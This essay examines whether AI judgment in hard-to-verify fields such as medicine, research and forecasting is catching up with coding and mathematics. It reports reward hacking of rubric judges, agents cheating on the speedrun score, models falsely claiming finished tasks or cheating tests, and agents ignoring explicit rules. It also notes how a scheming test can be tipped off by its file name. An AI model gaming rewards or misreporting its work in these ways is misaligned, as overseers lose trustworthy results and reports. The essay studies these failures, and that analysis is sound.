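A difference in strictness can't explain the falling scores, because a consistently stricter judge would give lower scores throughout training. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit. This suggests that the scores fell because the answers got worse, rather than because the stronger judge became biased against the trained model's style.

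Some of the criteria encouraged this. One question was about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Its rubric gave credit for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for mentioning each of two technical names at least twice. A model can meet both criteria without answering the question.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, traced the failure to two causes. They trained a model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as often as experts agree with one another.

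The first cause is judge error. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. The weak judge typically erred by passing an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting a claim the answer never made, or accepting something merely on the same topic.

Part of the rise under the weak judge could have occurred because genuine improvements ran out while borderline marks kept changing. But quality also fell. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

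Even the strong judge was less reliable during training than in earlier tests, where it wrongly credited only about 5% of criteria on the starting model's medical answers. Training reinforces whatever the judge passes, so its mistakes make up a larger share of the gains than of ordinary answers. A judge that is highly accurate on a fixed set of answers may therefore still provide a poor reward for training.

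The second cause is that rubrics leave things out. The panel compared medical answers from the starting model and the model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

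About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only about 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that ruled something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. A better judge can't fix this, because it would still be applying a rubric that omits the problem.

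### How far the fixes go

Scale Labs presented rubric dropout in September 2026 as a one-line fix. At each step, the training program ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria, the same ones for all answers to a prompt so that their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion adds no reward when that criterion is ignored, while a generally better answer still scores well.

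With about half the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Quality still declined, and in science it fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept. Removing related criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late averages, depending on the subject and model size. Almost every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

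Dropout raised the peak score only slightly, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. So it makes training past that point less harmful, but it doesn't let Yang and colleagues get much better answers by using more computing power. Motwani and colleagues tried a similar form of dropout on fiction, where it raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%, compared with 73.9% for their own method.

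Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when to stop without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score. Stopping at the peak can prevent damage, but the peak also confirms that the useful part of training is over.

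Other researchers try to write better rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* traces the problem to rewards that can't reliably separate excellent answers from very good ones. It proposes rubrics with criteria chosen to distinguish among strong, varied answers, and reports that they greatly reduce reward hacking. Telling the best answers apart matters for catching up with verifiable domains because a model close to expert level produces few obviously bad answers. But the method needs examples of excellent work and someone who can recognise them.

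Training with judges that reason can make gaming harder to detect, because the resulting high scores can look like successful training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models gamed non-reasoning judges of every size. Models trained with reasoning judges instead learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

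Researchers are also getting better at detecting the failure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system that gives the judge known biases, so researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six training runs in which the model had gamed the judge.

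Most of the failures came from small models and cheap judges, and a leading company can afford better ones. But Yang and colleagues could see quality falling only because they had a stronger judge than the one used in training. A company that already uses its best model as the training judge has no stronger model to check it, so it has to rely on people to do so.

### The "universal verifier"

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated the quality of a model's output. Palazzolo and Woo's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* described problems in the model's development that researchers hoped to overcome with advances in reinforcement learning.

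People who pieced together the press accounts thought the method was something more ordinary, a judge model that looks up sources and uses them to check another model's answers. The judge would have more computing power and better tools than the model it was grading. They acknowledged that journalists might have misunderstood the method.

If that description is right, the verifier would help most with questions whose answers are known but take a lot of work to check. A judge that searches the literature can catch a false claim about a drug or a misquoted law. It can't look up whether an untested research idea will work, or settle a question that its sources all get wrong, as physicists once did with the aether.

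The reports are therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but only weak evidence that it succeeded for hard-to-verify tasks in general. As with Deep Research, better answers from GPT-5 or its successors wouldn't show which kind of training produced them.

Some companies have since published their methods in detail. Jia and colleagues work at Alibaba, Yu and colleagues work at Huawei, and some of Motwani's co-authors are at Microsoft. Jia's team adjusted their judge's general instructions to make its verdicts match human preferences as closely as possible on about 2,000 pairs of answers. They report that replacing a reward model with this judge produced consistent gains, including on Alibaba's internal tests.

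These papers show that companies are working on open-ended training and how they do it, but they are much less informative about the leading models. The largest model trained in the Scale AI and fiction experiments had 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks required a single answer or story. Research planning is closer to the judgment that matters for buffer time. Motwani and colleagues note that others already train models on it with rubric rewards, and they propose extending their own method to such work by adding criteria one stage at a time, for example first for finding sources and then for combining them. They haven't tested this yet.

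### How to test a laboratory's claim

Suppose an AI company announces that it can now train judgment as effectively as mathematics. Four kinds of evidence would make the claim credible.

The graders should be independent of the training judge. A model from another company is better than the training judge, but a model trained against a reasoning judge can learn to fool other judges too. The main result should therefore come from human experts who don't know which model wrote which answer. The experts should also grade without the training rubric, because the panel in Mahmoud's study reversed its verdict when it no longer had the rubric. Experts make mistakes too, but the model has had less chance to learn how to exploit them.

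The gains should extend to fields that the company left out of the training. Yang and colleagues used new questions from the same subjects, and Motwani and colleagues trained separately for fiction and health. A company could train on medicine, law and fiction, then have experts grade research proposals. If the proposals didn't improve, the method might still work one field at a time. But each field would need its own rubrics, and progress would be slower and less even.

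The gains should also grow with the amount of training. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether a method keeps improving the model or helps only once, so the company should publish expert results from several points during training. If experts preferred the trained model to the original 60% of the time after 250 steps, and then 65%, 70% and 75% after each doubling, more computing power would probably bring more progress. Results of 60%, 70%, 70% and 64% would suggest that the model had started to exploit flaws in its judge. Motwani and colleagues show continued improvement, but they tracked it with judge models rather than people.

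Finally, accuracy shouldn't fall. Graders can prefer an answer because it is fuller and more confident, even if it contains more false statements, so they should count errors separately. In a research proposal, these would include wrong claims about earlier work and experiments that couldn't answer the question. Graders should also compare answers of similar length, since models trained on rubrics tend to write more.

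A company's claim that met all four conditions would show that developers can keep improving models' judgment by spending more on training. To show that judgment was catching up, the company would also have to show that the same spending improved judgment faster than it improved mathematics and coding.

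## Expert ratings of AI research

AI research would be the most important work on which to test any company's claim that it can train judgment. Systems that could do all of it could build their own successors, and safety research needs many of the same skills. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

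An expert rating is a grade from people skilled in the field, who ideally don't know whether a person or a model did the work. The ratings published so far suggest that models are much better at carrying out research than at directing it. But the studies are small and experts are rather unreliable at grading research, so the ratings are little help in judging how fast models are getting better at directing it.

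### Which parts of research a program can check

Research mixes verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test the hard-to-verify part, focuses on "research taste", which it defines as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions throughout a project. The table shows how people tell whether each kind of work was done well.

| Part of the work | How people find out whether it was done well |
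|---|---|
| Writing and running an experiment's code | Tests and the program's output |
| Beating a known score | Measuring the score again, often enough to rule out luck |
| Predicting which of two ideas will work better | Trying both, which may be expensive |
| Deciding when to abandon an approach | They rarely do, because nobody sees what it would have led to |
| Choosing the question | Other researchers' opinions, then years of later work |

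Even work that looks verifiable contains decisions that no program can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent searches another model for bad behaviour. A program can count the failures the agent finds, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what the model did.

AI could speed up research considerably without any of this judgment. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing:

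Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work 100 times faster, research goes about twice as fast. Speeding up that half by a factor of a million would barely help, because the other half would take as long as before. If AI did 90% of the work 100 times faster, research would go about nine times as fast.

According to Newsroom America, METR claimed in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that it saw no sustained doubling in its internal measures. Even if METR is right, the doubling would be weak evidence about AI's judgment, since fast coding alone could produce it.

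### Agents given unpublished research questions

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most complete test of agents on whole research projects. They call their method a shadow evaluation because an agent shadows a study people have already done. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. An agent then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer each question and write its own paper.

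Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorised the results or looked them up. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Within a day the agents had given up their most ambitious goals, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

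This is bad judgment because the agents treated weak tests as if they were strong. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a weak test gives a positive result for 30% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones. After a negative result, the idea still has a 16% chance of being right, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If the test instead detected 90% of right ideas, a negative result would cut the chance to under 3%, and dropping the idea would make sense.

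The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their own work, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers and continuing in the same unpromising direction. So at least part of the problem was their failure to act on criticism, which a better critic wouldn't fix.

Some of the failures had little to do with taste. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with less than half of their model budget spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. A program can count pages and dollars, so developers could train agents to follow such rules with ordinary verifiable rewards. That might improve the papers quickly, and a reviewer could then think the agents' judgment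 had improved when they had only become better at following rules.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, and others think they committed to an early view and couldn't use feedback. A commenter on the essay suggested that OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, might be part of the cause. The agents depend on that software as well as on the model to keep track of time, decide when to stop exploring and call for reviews.

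The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't have to choose the research question, so the study didn't test the part of research that is hardest to verify. It also predates Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the best human attempts in the TasteVal study. Even setting aside the newer model, the two results may not conflict, because each TasteVal problem came with a target score, so a model could check whether its last experiment had helped. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work that out for themselves.

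### METR's judgment tasks

METR's new task suite (Kinniment et al.) includes two tasks with no such score. In one, a model designs a new test of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers grade the design. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

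Designing an evaluation takes judgment because a test can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and might name the file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher probably wouldn't make. The model being tested could then tell from the name what the test was for and behave accordingly, which would make the results worthless even though the code ran without errors.

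According to the press accounts, METR's staff found none of these designs useful but rated those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if "the bar" is a minimum standard for a competent design and "useful" means METR would want to run the test. Or the verdict on usefulness may cover all the models METR tested, most of them weaker than Opus 5.5.

Newsroom America doesn't define the bar or give the number of designs METR graded, so neither explanation is certain. Under either explanation, the designs improved within a year, but METR still had no AI-designed evaluation that it wanted. A "borderline" grade is also the one most likely to change with a different grader.

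For the philosophy task, METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. METR had already included it among five tasks in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments. This matters for safety research because much of it consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet, which experiments can't settle.

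A task that treats human ratings as the correct answers can show that models are worse than people, but it becomes less informative as models improve. A model that noticed a flaw all the raters had missed would lose marks for it.

### When there is a score to beat

Agents should do better when they can measure their own progress. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The target never changes and anyone can time a run, so the only hard part is coming up with ideas.

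The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared AI agents with people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The costs include human labour, computing power for experiments and running the AI.

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had a Claude model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

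The agents started from an already highly optimised record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

At $2,500 per 1% gain, people would have achieved about 1.3% with $3,300 and 4% with $10,000. The best agents were therefore good value for the first small gains and then mostly stopped finding more. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. If it were $5,000 per 1%, the gain from Opus 4.8 would have replaced $7,500 of human work instead of $3,750. Either figure is small compared with the roughly $250,000 METR estimates people have put into the speedrun in total.

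The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many weren't very original. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as parameter adjustments. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the budget figures, since adjusting parameters can produce a few easy gains and then stops helping.

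The maintainer's verdict was also much better than the one METR's staff gave the AI-designed evaluations. On the speedrun, an agent can time each idea and discard the failures before anyone sees them, but an agent designing an evaluation has no comparable measurement to use. The maintainer was also judging small changes to a mature project, which demand less than designing a whole new test. The difference between 70% and none therefore probably comes partly from how easily the agent can check its work and partly from the size of the task.

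The agents tried several times to cheat on the score, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which gave a good time but would be useless in practice. The experiment didn't test models newer than Opus 4.8 or people working together with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

In safety research, the hard part is often finding a score worth improving. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people choose the safety measures and agents improve a method's scores on them. One such measure is "performance gap recovered", used in experiments where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. It is the share of the stronger model's advantage in ability that remains despite the weak supervision.

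An agent can try hundreds of training methods and keep whichever scores highest on a given measure. Success would be valuable research, but the important judgment went into inventing the measure and deciding that it is relevant to supervising superhuman AI. Bowkis and colleagues place the invention of such measures in a later stage of automation. A high score on a measure that people supplied is therefore better evidence about AI's verifiable skills than about its judgment.

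### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Choosing what to try is easier to study on its own, because experts can read many short proposals in the time it takes to review one paper. In the best-known study of this kind, AI seemed to have caught up by 2024. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers rated these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues gave people and the model the same topics and put all the ideas into the same writing style, so that style wouldn't reveal the author.

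The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas. However, when Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked high or low, the groups agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea from a person or a model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whose idea it was. Ratings fell far more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

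So the 2024 ratings had overstated the AI's judgment. An idea can sound original because nobody has tried it, but sometimes that's because it doesn't work, and a reviewer who reads only the proposal can't easily tell. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may have better ideas, but ratings based only on their proposals could overstate their judgment too.

Checking judgments of research ideas against existing results takes less work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task is to predict which idea did better on a set of benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, all published after their model's training data cutoff.

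On pairs of research ideas from natural language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on the same pairs as the experts, 77% on the full test, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than chance.

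Of these results, this one best supports the expectation that AI will catch up. The models learned from what happened when people tried the ideas, so they weren't limited to the level of the experts, who were guessing. The result shows that developers can train one part of research judgment directly once enough outcomes have accumulated. That part is narrow, though, because predicting which of two methods will score higher helps researchers plan experiments but not judge whether the problem is worth solving. o3's failure also suggests that, at least in 2025, general ability wasn't enough to produce this skill.

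*TastyBench* tried to get closer to measuring importance by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, and leading models did badly. It also suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for quality, with good reason, since a paper can attract them because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous. A model's skill at predicting citations may therefore differ from its skill at judging research.

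### How much the graders can tell

Two rejected papers are very little evidence about how often agents succeed. Even if experts would accept 70% of such agents' papers, they would reject both papers in a sample of two 9% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues learned more from the logs, because each run contained many decisions and the same mistakes recurred, but they call their findings tentative.

Measuring a trend takes far more papers. Suppose the acceptance rate rose from 20% for one generation of models to 50% for the next. Researchers would need about 39 papers from each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual standard of statistical significance. The shadow evaluations took more than 50 hours of log reading per paper. At that rate, 78 papers would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person.

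Tests made of short comparisons are bigger but still imprecise. TASTE, which is built from ratings of safety proposals, contains 92 comparisons. If a model scored 77%, Baig and colleagues' estimate for a human researcher, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, so TASTE could easily miss a year of moderate progress.

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations may have been too harsh, because they knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out both problems, and add that some members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited co-authors who don't all share that view, and would like to include people who disagree with it in the core team next time.

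They had a good reason for accepting these problems. Blind peer review would have hidden the author, but reviewers at AI conferences are often careless or working outside their own field, and a surge in submissions has made this worse. The original researchers knew exactly which shortcuts would fail, and requiring graders with no stake in the answer can mean losing that expertise.

Experts' standards also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers collected ratings of ideas in two waves and tuned an AI system to match the first. The tuned system seemed to choose better ideas, but the improvement vanished once the researchers allowed for the shift in raters' standards. Raters valued much the same things in both waves, such as originality and feasibility, but changed how many points they gave.

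That is a problem for any comparison across years, possibly including METR's. Suppose graders gave a model's designs 3 out of 10 last year and a newer model's designs 5 this year. If they would now give the old designs a 4, the real improvement is one point, not two.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that if training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, better ratings may come with mistakes that are harder to find. AI-written papers also share errors, since many agents may have the same weights and training data. A reviewer who counts these papers as independent confirmations can become far too confident.

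Suppose an AI model writes ten papers that support the same conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten papers are fatally flawed is about one in ten million. If the flaws all come from the same problem in the model, the chance is 20%. More papers by that model would then appear to strengthen the conclusion without making it more reliable.

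A persuasive report can also describe work that never happened. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own tests, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Graders who see only the finished paper will miss some of this, which is a good reason to read the logs despite the effort.

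The ratings still have some value because their errors don't all go in the same direction. Graders who know they're reading a machine's work may be too harsh, while those who read only a proposal seem to be too generous. The failures in the shadow evaluations are also hard to explain as prejudice against machines, since the logs record mistakes such as an agent dropping a good idea after testing it on bad data.

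### How to get ratings worth trusting

The most useful addition to a shadow evaluation would be a human control. A researcher new to the question would get the same six days and budget as the agent, and the reviewers would judge both papers without knowing who wrote them. Nobody knows whether the original researchers would have accepted a newcomer's six-day answer to a question that had taken them months. If they rejected 80% of such papers from people, two rejections for AI would be very weak evidence that it does worse than people.

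Models have recognisable writing habits, so removing the names isn't enough to blind reviewers. Si and colleagues addressed this by putting every idea into the same style. Full papers are harder to disguise, so reviewers should also guess whether a person or a model wrote each one. If they guess correctly about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they're nearly always right, readers should treat the ratings as unblinded.

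Several raters are better than one, up to a point. Suppose a single rater's score is typically off by σ points, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. For the average of n raters, the typical error is:

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With σ = 1 and r = 0.25, the error falls from 1 point with one rater to 0.66 with four and 0.54 with sixteen, and it never drops below 0.5 however many raters are added. It is therefore well worth paying for four raters but hardly worth paying for sixteen. The raters have the remaining error in common, so recruiting people from different schools of thought helps more than recruiting more people.

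Studies should also publish how often their raters agree. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "borderline above the bar" means that all four raters thought so or that two rated the work highly and two rated it poorly. To correct for drifting standards, each round of grading should include some work from earlier rounds, without labelling it as older, so that the same people rate work from old and new models on the same day.

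When all the raters share an error, the remedy is instead to wait. Bowkis and colleagues note that science has usually recovered from bad judgment because later work exposed it. This happens sooner in physics, where researchers can readily test a hypothesis, than in psychology. For AI research, six months or a year may be enough for others to repeat the experiments and see whether anything useful followed. Si and colleagues, for example, would have reached the wrong answer if they had evaluated only the proposals.

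Clear evidence that AI is catching up would require a study with most of these safeguards, in which agents choose their own questions. For example, 40 agents and 40 experienced researchers might each get a month, the same budget and a broad subject such as making models more honest. Independent experts would then grade the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the experts preferred the agents' papers about half the time, and as many of the agents' findings as the researchers' held up a year later, AI would have reached the level of experienced researchers at a task that includes choosing what to study.

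Running the same contest against less experienced researchers would show whether the lag was shrinking. Suppose, with invented dates, that models matched doctoral students at programming experiments in January 2025 and at choosing and pursuing questions in January 2027. Judgment would have lagged by 24 months. If models matched experienced researchers at programming experiments in January 2026 and at choosing and pursuing questions in April 2027, the lag would have shrunk to 15 months.

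Even that result would apply only partly to safety research, because it depends heavily on the year of waiting. If a safety claim is unsafe to verify, experts would have to rely on their first judgment.

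## Forecasting and strategic advice

Many forecasts can be checked within weeks, while a research finding may take years to prove right or wrong. A forecaster estimating the chance of an early election has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and nobody can check the estimate at the time. Once the outcome is known, a program can score the estimate along with thousands of others. Forecasting also matters for strategic advice, because choosing between plans requires predicting where each would lead.

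By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on short-term questions. This is one of the clearest cases of AI catching up with skilled human judgment, but this may be partly because forecasting is easier to check than it looks.

### The Brier score

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability, f, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

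Brier score = (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an election that happens and 30% to a strike that doesn't. The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by claiming 90%.

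Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average score, expressed as a percentage. The forecaster above gets 74.5%. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

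ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also became the first AI to rank above them on market questions. Progress had been faster than expected. Earlier that year, Kučinskas and colleagues had used a linear extrapolation to project parity in May 2027, though with a confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

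Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is uncertain. In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, put the Brier Index on market questions at 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions from a single round in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is getting old, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

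A bigger problem for measuring judgment is that ForecastBench's questions come with the market price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus calculates that an entrant could score 70.9 by simply submitting that price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

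The comparison is still fair because the superforecasters had the prices too, but the scores show AI's own judgment mainly in the few points above 70.9. Dominus also tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately, since other people had already singled them out, and found that both beat the price (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Cassi seems to add about as much to the crowd's opinion as superforecasters do, but there is much less evidence for this than the size of the benchmark suggests.

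Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did. Its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. The Fed meets only eight times a year, so a test going back to November 2024 covers about a dozen decisions, too few to settle whether AI can find the market's mistakes.

Early rankings can also be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

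### Bots against professionals

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027. Its tournaments between bots and Pros are a cleaner test than ForecastBench because both sides answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A bot with web access may still find prices on other platforms.

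Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically secure lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
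| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result comes from 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies an interval from about −6.5 to 6, so there were fewer shared questions or bigger differences between the teams on each one. Pooling the two seasons gives −1.0, with an interval from about −4 to 2. The Pros may still be slightly ahead, but their 20-point lead from mid-2025 has almost gone.

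In spring, the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But a team can win more questions without forecasting better overall. If events happen 95% of the time, someone who always says 99% beats someone who always says 95% on 95 out of 100 questions, yet gets a slightly worse average Brier score because the larger penalties on the five misses outweigh the gains on the rest. Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'.

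Individual Pros are still harder for bots to beat than one would expect from the team scores. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Better software around the language models has also contributed to the bots' improvement. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, each made from one model, a standard prompt and a summary of the news. One of these won the bot tournament in early 2025, but none made the top ten in spring 2026. That season's winner ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of multiple runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, puts ordinary models about six months behind such specialised systems. If that's right, better software has brought parity forward by months rather than years.

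The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on one leaderboard, attracts more attention but is weaker evidence. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In spring, people had taken the top two places. But each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says luck plays a large part in every such contest. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in spring but missed the top five in summer.

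In a contest with hundreds of entrants, the winner is both skilled and lucky, so the September win doesn't show that AI has a secure lead. It is also unclear whether the bots could see the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus normally displays. Any bot that saw it would have had the same head start as ForecastBench's entrants.

### Was forecasting verifiable all along?

Forecasts are slow to verify, but their outcomes are not contested, and past questions already have answers. A developer can take a question from 2024, give a model only documents from before the event, and use 1 minus the Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) as the reward. Suppose the model makes four attempts, forecasting 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. The rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. Training makes the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely because their rewards are above the average of 0.70.

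A single outcome is a noisy training signal because unlikely events sometimes happen, and training on them pushes the model toward worse forecasts. Over thousands of questions these errors largely cancel out, because accurate probabilities earn the highest average reward.

Forecasting also suits repeated practice unusually well. A forecast about an election rarely affects the election, so a developer can run the same question a thousand times without simulating how the world would react. According to Hindustan Times, forecasting companies already give their bots snapshots of old data, see how different instructions would have changed the predictions, and learn from the mistakes.

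The clearest evidence that training on past outcomes works comes from AI research, where a model trained by Wen and colleagues beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better. In general forecasting, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip came close to superforecasters. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it holds up, it would suggest that developers can train a model to forecast well without giving it the general ability of a leading model.

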